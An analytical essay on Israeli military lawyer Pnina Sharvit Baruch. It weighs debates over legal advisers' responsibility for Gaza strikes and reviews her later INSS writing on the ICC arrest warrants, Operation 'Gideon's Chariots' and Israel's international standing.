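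Both could be right about who was responsible, because a minister can accept responsibility without relieving others of theirs. Barak could answer politically for the war while a lawyer answered for a bad opinion and a pilot for dropping a bomb. Taken literally, his statement would excuse far too much, because the laws of armed conflict place duties on individuals. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian commits a crime whatever the defence minister says afterwards.

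Barak also said that the lawyers' part in operational decisions "emphasizes the ethical nature of the IDF". This makes it harder for him to exempt them from blame. If a lawyer's approval is evidence that an attack was proper, the lawyer has contributed to the attack and must bear some responsibility if the approval was wrong.

A lawyer's responsibility for a strike depends on what she knew and said. Suppose a commander tells his legal adviser that a house contains rockets and no people, and she approves the strike. If he knew that a family was inside, the fault is his. But if he tells her about the family and she replies that a fighter's relatives don't count as civilians, she has removed an objection that might have stopped him, though he may still be guilty.

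The police strike was closer to the second case, because the lawyers knew whom the army meant to kill and supplied the legal argument for killing them. If the strike was unlawful, as the United Nations mission found and Israel denied, the department's opinion was very likely relevant to it.

Daniel Reisner's view fell between Barak's and Ben-Naftali's. He told Feldman and Blau that the commander was responsible for the decision, but that everyone who took part in making it, "the lawyer included, is a partner to the decision". He described a case in which the army had fifteen minutes to decide on an operation that might harm civilians. A senior officer came in, pointed at Reisner and asked whether he had authorised it yet. Reisner explained at length that the decision was theirs, but still told them what he was inclined to think. In another case, he warned an officer that going any further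 would be illegal and would probably lead to legal proceedings, and the officer stopped. An adviser who can stop an officer this way has real power over an attack, even without the authority to order one.

Geva came to a similar conclusion from her interviews. Officially, the lawyers had no operational responsibility, but commanders relied on their advice to make a decision legitimate, and she thought this gave the lawyers some responsibility. The lawyers disagreed about whether morality was part of their job. One told her that it was not relevant to the team's work, while another said that the legal expert was the one who made sure nobody forgot about it in the enthusiasm to achieve the goal.

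The same thesis uses a distinction drawn by Kathleen Clark, an American legal scholar who wrote about the US government's opinions on torture. An advocate looks for the best case for what a client wants, while an adviser whose opinion will shape what the client does next has to give a reasonable reading of the law, even if the client hates it. Reisner blurred these roles when he said that the department, as the army's lawyers, would try to defend cases in grey areas. That approach is fine in court after an attack. Before the attack, a commander needs to know whether it is lawful, which is a much higher standard than whether a lawyer might be able to defend it.

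One of Geva's interviewees, who had worked on Operation Cast Lead, showed why the lower standard was tempting. He said he had gone down "unpleasant paths" so that the commander would see he was trying to understand the army's limitations. Some commanders were afraid to ask their legal adviser anything because they expected him to say no. If a lawyer refuses too often, commanders may stop consulting him, which does not help civilians either.

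But this doesn't prove that the department's opinions were unreasonable, and Ben-Naftali called her own charge an assumption. Gabriella Blum, a former officer of the department who taught at Harvard Law School, rejected the wider claim that the law had become bankrupt. She told Feldman and Blau that people could use the law's distinctions cynically, but that this was a reason to adapt them to wars against groups like Hamas rather than scrap them. If Blum is right, critics have to judge the opinions individually, but the army kept most of them secret.

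American lawyers had faced the same accusation. The Forward compared the dispute with the one over John Yoo, the government attorney whose opinions had drastically narrowed the definition of torture. The British lawyer Philippe Sands argued in his book *Torture Team* that legal advisers shared responsibility for prisoner abuse they had permitted. Once the main torture opinions became public, anyone could read them and decide whether a competent lawyer could have written them in good faith, but Sharvit Baruch's critics had only newspaper accounts of her department's advice.

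Jack Goldsmith's case is closer to hers because it also involved a move to a university. Goldsmith had headed the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises the government on what it may lawfully do. When he went to Harvard Law School in 2004, journalists and some of the faculty challenged his appointment because of his advice to the Bush administration, including a memo on detainees, but Harvard kept him. Goldsmith had also withdrawn earlier opinions on interrogation, so there was public evidence that he had told his own government no. Sharvit Baruch said her department had stopped attacks too, but she could not show which ones. Harvard's decision settled only whether Goldsmith could teach there, and a university can reasonably employ a lawyer whose past advice is still in dispute.

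### What she taught

Sharvit Baruch taught at the law faculty from 2009 to 2014, according to her curriculum vitae at the IJL. She gave the main course on public international law, which covers the general rules between states, as well as seminars on the legal aspects of the Israeli–Arab conflict. Ziv Bohrer was the teaching assistant for the main course until 2011, according to his curriculum vitae (Bar-Ilan University, 2024). He too had been a military lawyer, in the Military Advocate General's Corps.

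She probably began teaching in March 2009, after the war, since The Jerusalem Post described her class that month as her first. Israel National News wrote that she "resumed" teaching then, and Bohrer dates his work on her course from 2008, but he was probably counting by the academic year that began that autumn.

In 2011 and 2012 she also taught international law to senior officers at the National Security College, also known as the National Defense College. Her students were likely to command or plan operations, so she was again explaining the rules to the kind of people her department had advised, but she was not approving particular targets. In 2012 and 2015 she judged the Israeli round of a competition on the laws of armed conflict run by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes those laws.

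## What has she done and argued at INSS?

Sharvit Baruch joined the Institute for National Security Studies in 2012, while she was still teaching at Tel Aviv University. The institute dates from 2006 and incorporates the Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. It researches Israel's security and writes for ministers, the defence establishment and the public. In Sharvit Baruch and Kurz (2014), *Law and National Security*, the institute describes itself as strictly non-partisan and holds authors responsible for their own opinions. But it has close ties to the army. Amos Yadlin, the general who led the 2002 team that debated how many bystanders a missile may kill, oversaw its policy work for more than a decade, according to Wind.

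For years she ran the institute's programme on law and national security. The IJL describes the programme as dealing with the use of force, occupation, counter-terrorism and the legal side of the conflict with the Palestinians, with a focus on current events. She published her opinions there, often about decisions in which she had no part, rather than giving secret advice before a decision as she had in the army.

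Her current title is less clear. Undated biographies at the IJL, Forum Dvorah and Lawfare, an American website on law and security, list her as head of the law programme. Her INSS page, which includes work from October 2026, lists her only as a senior researcher. Notes under two of her recent articles list her as director of another programme, on Israel and the global powers. She has probably given up the law programme. Outside the institute, she is a vice president of the IJL and represents Forum Dvorah on a NATO advisory panel on women, peace and security. The forum's page describes her as both its chair and its former chair.

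### Early work on Syria and on drones

The 2014 collection she edited with Anat Kurz has chapters on targeted killing, cyber warfare and the protection of offshore gas platforms, and one on legal advisers in wartime by Ziv Bohrer, her former teaching assistant. In the preface, she and Kurz argue that a government that ignores the law may damage its own security, just as it would by ignoring military facts.

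In her own chapter, written with Brandon Weinstock, Sharvit Baruch examines whether the United States could lawfully have attacked Syria after the Syrian government killed more than 1,000 civilians with chemical weapons in August 2013. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack. Russia and China had blocked authorisation, and Syria had not attacked the United States or its allies in the region.

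Some lawyers argue that a state may strike first if waiting would mean losing its last chance to defend itself effectively. Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock doubted that even this generous test was met, because nothing indicated that Syria was about to use the weapons abroad or that terrorists were about to get them. They also rejected a suggestion by John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, that collective self-defence could cover a strike meant to deter future chemical attacks. So she was willing to read the law strictly against Israel's main ally, even though the moral reasons for acting were strong. The chapter covers the law on when a state may go to war, though, not the law on how an army may fight, which is at issue in the disputes about her department.

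In *Killing from afar*, an article in the magazine Israel Defense, she told Arkin (2016) that a drone was just another platform, so its attacks were lawful or unlawful for the same reasons as those from a manned aircraft. Opponents feared that distance would make killing feel like a video game. She answered that a drone's operator could divert a missile from children just as a pilot could. She worried more about weapons that made decisions by themselves. She thought that even these could be lawful if they respected distinction and proportionality and kept a "man-in-the-loop", though she didn't say whether that person must approve every target or only be able to stop an attack. She preferred restrictions to a ban, because democracies might obey a ban while other states ignored it, and she compared autonomous weapons with chemical and nuclear ones. The comparison with chemical weapons does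 little to support her preference, since states have dealt with those mainly by banning them.

### Who can judge an attack?

Much of her work at INSS defends Israel against international investigators. She wrote a rebuttal to a United Nations commission's 2015 report on the 2014 war in Gaza. According to Wind, she argued that the commission was poorly equipped to investigate and, in particular, could not assess proportionality because it did not know what military advantage Israel had expected from each strike.

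Under the proportionality rule, whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander was aiming at and what harm to civilians he expected. Suppose a bomb destroys a house and kills six members of a family. An investigator who arrives later can count the dead, but she can't tell from the rubble whether the target was one man with a rifle or a headquarters directing rockets at a town, or whether the commander thought the family was at home.

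Sharvit Baruch is right about the rule, but her argument implies that if the army, which holds the information, publishes nothing, no outsider can ever judge whether one of its attacks was proportionate. Yet Wind reports that in May 2021 the law programme defended Israel's offensive in Gaza as proportionate during the fighting. It is hard to see how a research institute could know enough to judge during a war if the United Nations couldn't a year later.

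Investigators can also find out, without the army's files, whether the residents received a warning and whether the army kept using a method after seeing its results. A commander who knows that ten similar strikes have killed families has little reason to expect that another will be harmless.

In The Jerusalem Post's *‘ICC may not be equipped to rule on war crimes’*, she also objected that the ICC lacked practitioners of military law. Her concern is reasonable, because judges who have never seen a targeting decision may expect more certainty than commanders have. But the court can hear expert witnesses on subjects its judges don't know, and former military lawyers bring loyalties as well as experience.

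Maya Wind, the scholar who criticised the university for hiring Sharvit Baruch, sees this work as legal cover for the army. In Wind's view, the programme brings soldiers and academics together to produce legal interpretations that defend Israeli operations, including methods Sharvit Baruch had overseen, such as roof knocking. In 2022 the programme published a rebuttal of Amnesty International's report accusing Israel of apartheid. It also published a report that disputed the ICC's jurisdiction and advised the government on how to block the court's investigations.

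Wind also quotes Sharvit Baruch's plan for influencing the law. She complained that "tendentious interpretations" were limiting what armies could do, and she wanted Israeli lawyers to work with other armies' legal advisers, publish, write blogs and keep in touch with the scholars who shape the field. The plan expands on what she had told the conference in June 2009.

This is not improper in itself, since human rights organisations also publish and lobby for their reading of the law, and she was open about her aim. Wind's more serious charge is that the programme helps Israel escape accountability. If that were all it did, people writing for it would have little reason to accuse Israel of anything grave. Wind's examples all support the charge, but what Sharvit Baruch wrote during the next war fits it much less well.

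### The arrest warrants

That war began after the Hamas-led massacres in Israel on 7 October 2023. By the following summer, Sharvit Baruch (2024) warned in the INSS publication *Israel on the Dangerous Path to International Isolation* that the country's standing had fallen so far that its economy and security were at risk. She blamed an organised campaign against Israel, but she also described how differently the war looked from abroad. Israelis were talking about the hostages and their own dead, while foreign media showed the destruction of Gaza and tens of thousands of Palestinian casualties.

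On 21 November 2024, three ICC judges unanimously issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, until recently the defence minister. As a general, Gallant had headed the command that left its legal adviser out of the main assessment before Cast Lead. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe the two men were responsible for using starvation as a method of warfare, for murder, persecution and other inhumane acts, and for failing to prevent two deliberate attacks on civilians. They also issued a warrant for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif.

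In INSS's *The Arrest Warrants From the International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2024), Sharvit Baruch and Tammy Caner, a lawyer in the law programme, called the court's decision grave and unjust. They argued that the judges had ignored how hard it is to fight an enemy that builds its positions in and under civilian buildings, and had given Israel almost no credit for the aid it let in. They wrote that the court's 59 earlier warrants were all for members of terrorist organisations or leading figures from countries such as Libya, Sudan and Russia, and that this was the first time it had sought to arrest the leaders of a democracy.

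Some of their evidence of bias is weak. They say the judges relied exclusively on aid organisations, United Nations reports and data from Hamas, but they also say the evidence is confidential, so they can't have known what else was in it. They recall that ICC judges once pressed a reluctant prosecutor to investigate the deaths of ten Turkish activists on the 2010 Gaza flotilla. But the appeal judges sided with the prosecutor, which one would not expect of a court set against Israel. Their complaint about jurisdiction is stronger. They argue that the court's 2021 decision that Palestine counted as a state for its purposes disregarded both the ordinary tests of statehood and the limits on Palestinian authority in the Oslo agreements.

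Keitner (2024) called the decision "unsurprising" in the title of a Lawfare article, and Sharvit Baruch and Caner were not very surprised either. They blamed the court's one-sidedness but also noted that its judges had granted every known request for a warrant, which suggests that a request in an Israeli case could succeed without special hostility toward Israel.

About half of what Sharvit Baruch and Caner wrote concerns Israel's own behaviour. They wrote that ministers had talked about flattening Gaza, cutting off all supplies and expelling the population, and that hardly anyone in authority had repudiated these statements. They could excuse such talk in the first days after the massacres, but it had continued for months. The amount of aid entering Gaza fell sharply in October 2024, and they were not convinced by the official explanation that the Jewish holidays had caused delays. They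 also criticised the lack of action against Israelis who attacked Palestinians in the West Bank, and the opposition to questioning soldiers suspected of abusing detainees.

They thought the army's orders were better than the politicians' words. They said troops had been given restrictions that followed the laws of war, and lawyers had closely guided many operations. They concluded that Israel was in the "absurd situation" of limiting itself while looking lawless. Many orders may have been lawful, but they don't show what soldiers did, and the article itself mentions videos and testimony of questionable conduct by ground troops.

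Sharvit Baruch and Caner thought Israel's failure to investigate was the deciding factor. The ICC is supposed to act only when a country's own legal system doesn't, a principle called complementarity. If Israeli prosecutors were genuinely examining whether Gallant had starved civilians, the court would have to leave the case to them. The judges took six months to approve the warrants, compared with three weeks for Vladimir Putin's, and the two believed that an independent inquiry in that time would probably have influenced the result. They still wanted an inquiry, preferably a criminal one, but wrote that a commission of investigators, lawyers and military experts might be enough, and that including well-known foreigners would make it more credible. American sanctions against the court would not cancel the warrants.

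This proposal partly solves the problem in her earlier argument about the United Nations. If outsiders lack the information to judge an attack, then independent people with access to that information have to judge it. But the article also calls the allegations "baseless", and a genuine investigation can't start from that conclusion. It recommends the inquiry largely as protection against further warrants, so a critic like Wind could fairly call it another way of keeping the court out. The inquiry would work only if Israel were prepared to find that the accusations were true.

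### Operation “Gideon's Chariots”

Six months later she went much further, warning with Caner that parts of the plan for the army's operation in Gaza might amount to war crimes or crimes against humanity. The operation, called “Gideon's Chariots”, began in May 2025 with the declared aims of freeing the hostages and destroying Hamas as an army and a government. Their Hebrew article appeared on 29 May, while the operation was under way, and INSS's English version, *Operation “Gideon's Chariots”*, followed on 4 June.

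They acknowledged that officers and ministers had described the plan differently, and that some announcements might have been meant only to put pressure on Hamas. The article is therefore a warning about what the plan would mean if the politicians were serious.

The first danger was the removal of the population. According to reports, the army would move people out of about 70 percent of Gaza, which had some two million inhabitants, into designated zones. An army may evacuate civilians from a battlefield to protect them, but the evacuation must be temporary and take them somewhere safer, and the army may not force them to go. Nobody had promised the Gazans that they could return. Netanyahu had spoken of demolishing so many homes that people would have nowhere to return to and would be compelled to emigrate, and other politicians linked the operation to what they called "voluntary emigration".

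Sharvit Baruch and Caner concluded that the evacuation might be an end in itself. If its purpose was to drive people out of Gaza, it was unlawful even if it also kept them away from the fighting. They wrote that planned, wide-scale expulsion might count as ethnic cleansing, which they described as a crime against humanity. They added that critics might even see it as deliberately creating conditions meant to destroy a population, which is one of the forms of genocide defined in law. They said in the same sentence that Israel was not committing genocide, but gave no argument for this.

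The second danger was hunger and disease. Private American companies and a new body, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, were to hand out food at four sites, mostly in the south, while the army guarded the surroundings. Each site would serve up to 300,000 people, so the four would at first serve up to 1.2 million, roughly 800,000 fewer than lived in Gaza. The plan was to expand. Each family would get one package of basic food a week.

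The article asks what would happen to people who were too ill to reach a site or who stayed in the combat zones, and where hospitals would get supplies. Crowding so many people without sanitation could cause epidemics, looting and more deaths. If the plan failed to keep the population alive, it could be a war crime or a crime against humanity. Wanting to keep aid away from Hamas was legitimate, but it didn't release Israel from its duty to civilians.

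They also warned the government about the duties it would take on by staying. Occupying territory in wartime is not illegal in itself. But if the army held part of Gaza firmly enough to stop Hamas from governing there, Israel would become the occupying power in that part, even though the army called this "operational control". Israel would then have to provide food, water and medicine, keep order, and see to schools and health care.

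In its sharpest passage, the article says that if the government told the army to commit severe crimes, commanders would be "duty-bound to disobey" these illegal orders. Soldiers who carried out manifestly illegal orders could face prosecution. Sharvit Baruch was now telling officers that they could not rely on the defence Ehud Barak had offered for her in 2009, when he said that the politicians were responsible for Gaza, not those who served under them.

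She wrote all this from public reports, without the army's files. This does not necessarily contradict her criticism of the United Nations, because the two kinds of judgment need different evidence. Judging whether an air strike was proportionate requires intelligence the public never sees, but a government's intention to expel a population can show in what its ministers say and whether they promise to let people return.

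The article makes it hard to dismiss her work at INSS as legal cover, because she published it during the operation, in Hebrew as well as English, and used terms that foreign prosecutors could quote. But part of Wind's criticism still holds. Sharvit Baruch and Caner accused the politicians and said that the army was striving to uphold Israel's founding values. They asked the generals to explain publicly how the real plan differed from the rhetoric, but did not examine how the army had bombed and fought over the previous year and a half. She warned most strongly about unlawful orders that the army might receive from above, and much less about decisions that officers and their legal advisers made themselves.

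### Israel's international standing

In 2026 INSS published her analysis of whether Donald Trump's new Board of Peace was an initiative for Gaza or an alternative to the United Nations. She also wrote about the legal side of Iran's activity in the Strait of Hormuz, which was disrupting the world economy.

Her longer work that year returned to the subject of Israel's reputation. In an undated interview with the journal Arena, probably from Trump's first term, she had called the continuing occupation and control of the Palestinians the biggest disadvantage of Israeli diplomacy. She had also complained of racist remarks by ministers and warned Israel against friendships with far-right parties in Europe.

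In the policy paper *Israel's International Standing*, published on 13 October 2026, she treats international legitimacy as a strategic asset and rejects the idea that the whole world is against Israel and that its conduct therefore makes no difference. INSS's summary divides foreign opinion into four groups: a hostile core, ideological critics, people who are not hostile but have grown distant, and supporters. She wants Israel to fight the first group but also to accept responsibility and correct its behaviour in specific areas, since a government that treats everyone as part of the hostile core will lose people it could have kept.

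She made the case to a wider audience in *When does criticism of Israel cross into delegitimization?*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post. She wrote that many Israelis saw people abroad excuse the massacres of 2023 and decided that all criticism was hostile. She found this understandable but dangerous, because politicians could then dismiss complaints about civilian deaths, settler violence or the treatment of Gaza's population as attacks on the country's existence. She accused the current government of encouraging this view.

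She argued that foreign critics also had a duty. In her view, some of them reject any Jewish state and criticise Israel's policies as a means to that end. She said this group had brought words such as "genocide", "apartheid" and "colonialism" into ordinary discussion, disguised as legal findings. She thought one harm was to Palestinians who favour compromise, because it is hard to persuade people to make peace with a state they have learned to see as inherently criminal.

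Her advice to Israelis is sensible whether or not the charges against Israel are true. She sorts critics by whether they accept Israel as a Jewish state, but it is hard to decide who belongs in which group, and an accusation can be correct whatever the accuser wants. The charge of genocide is particularly hard for her because her own article on "Gideon's Chariots" had set out how a critic might use legal reasoning to conclude that the government's plan amounted to genocide. She therefore can't treat everyone who uses the word as an enemy of Israel's existence.
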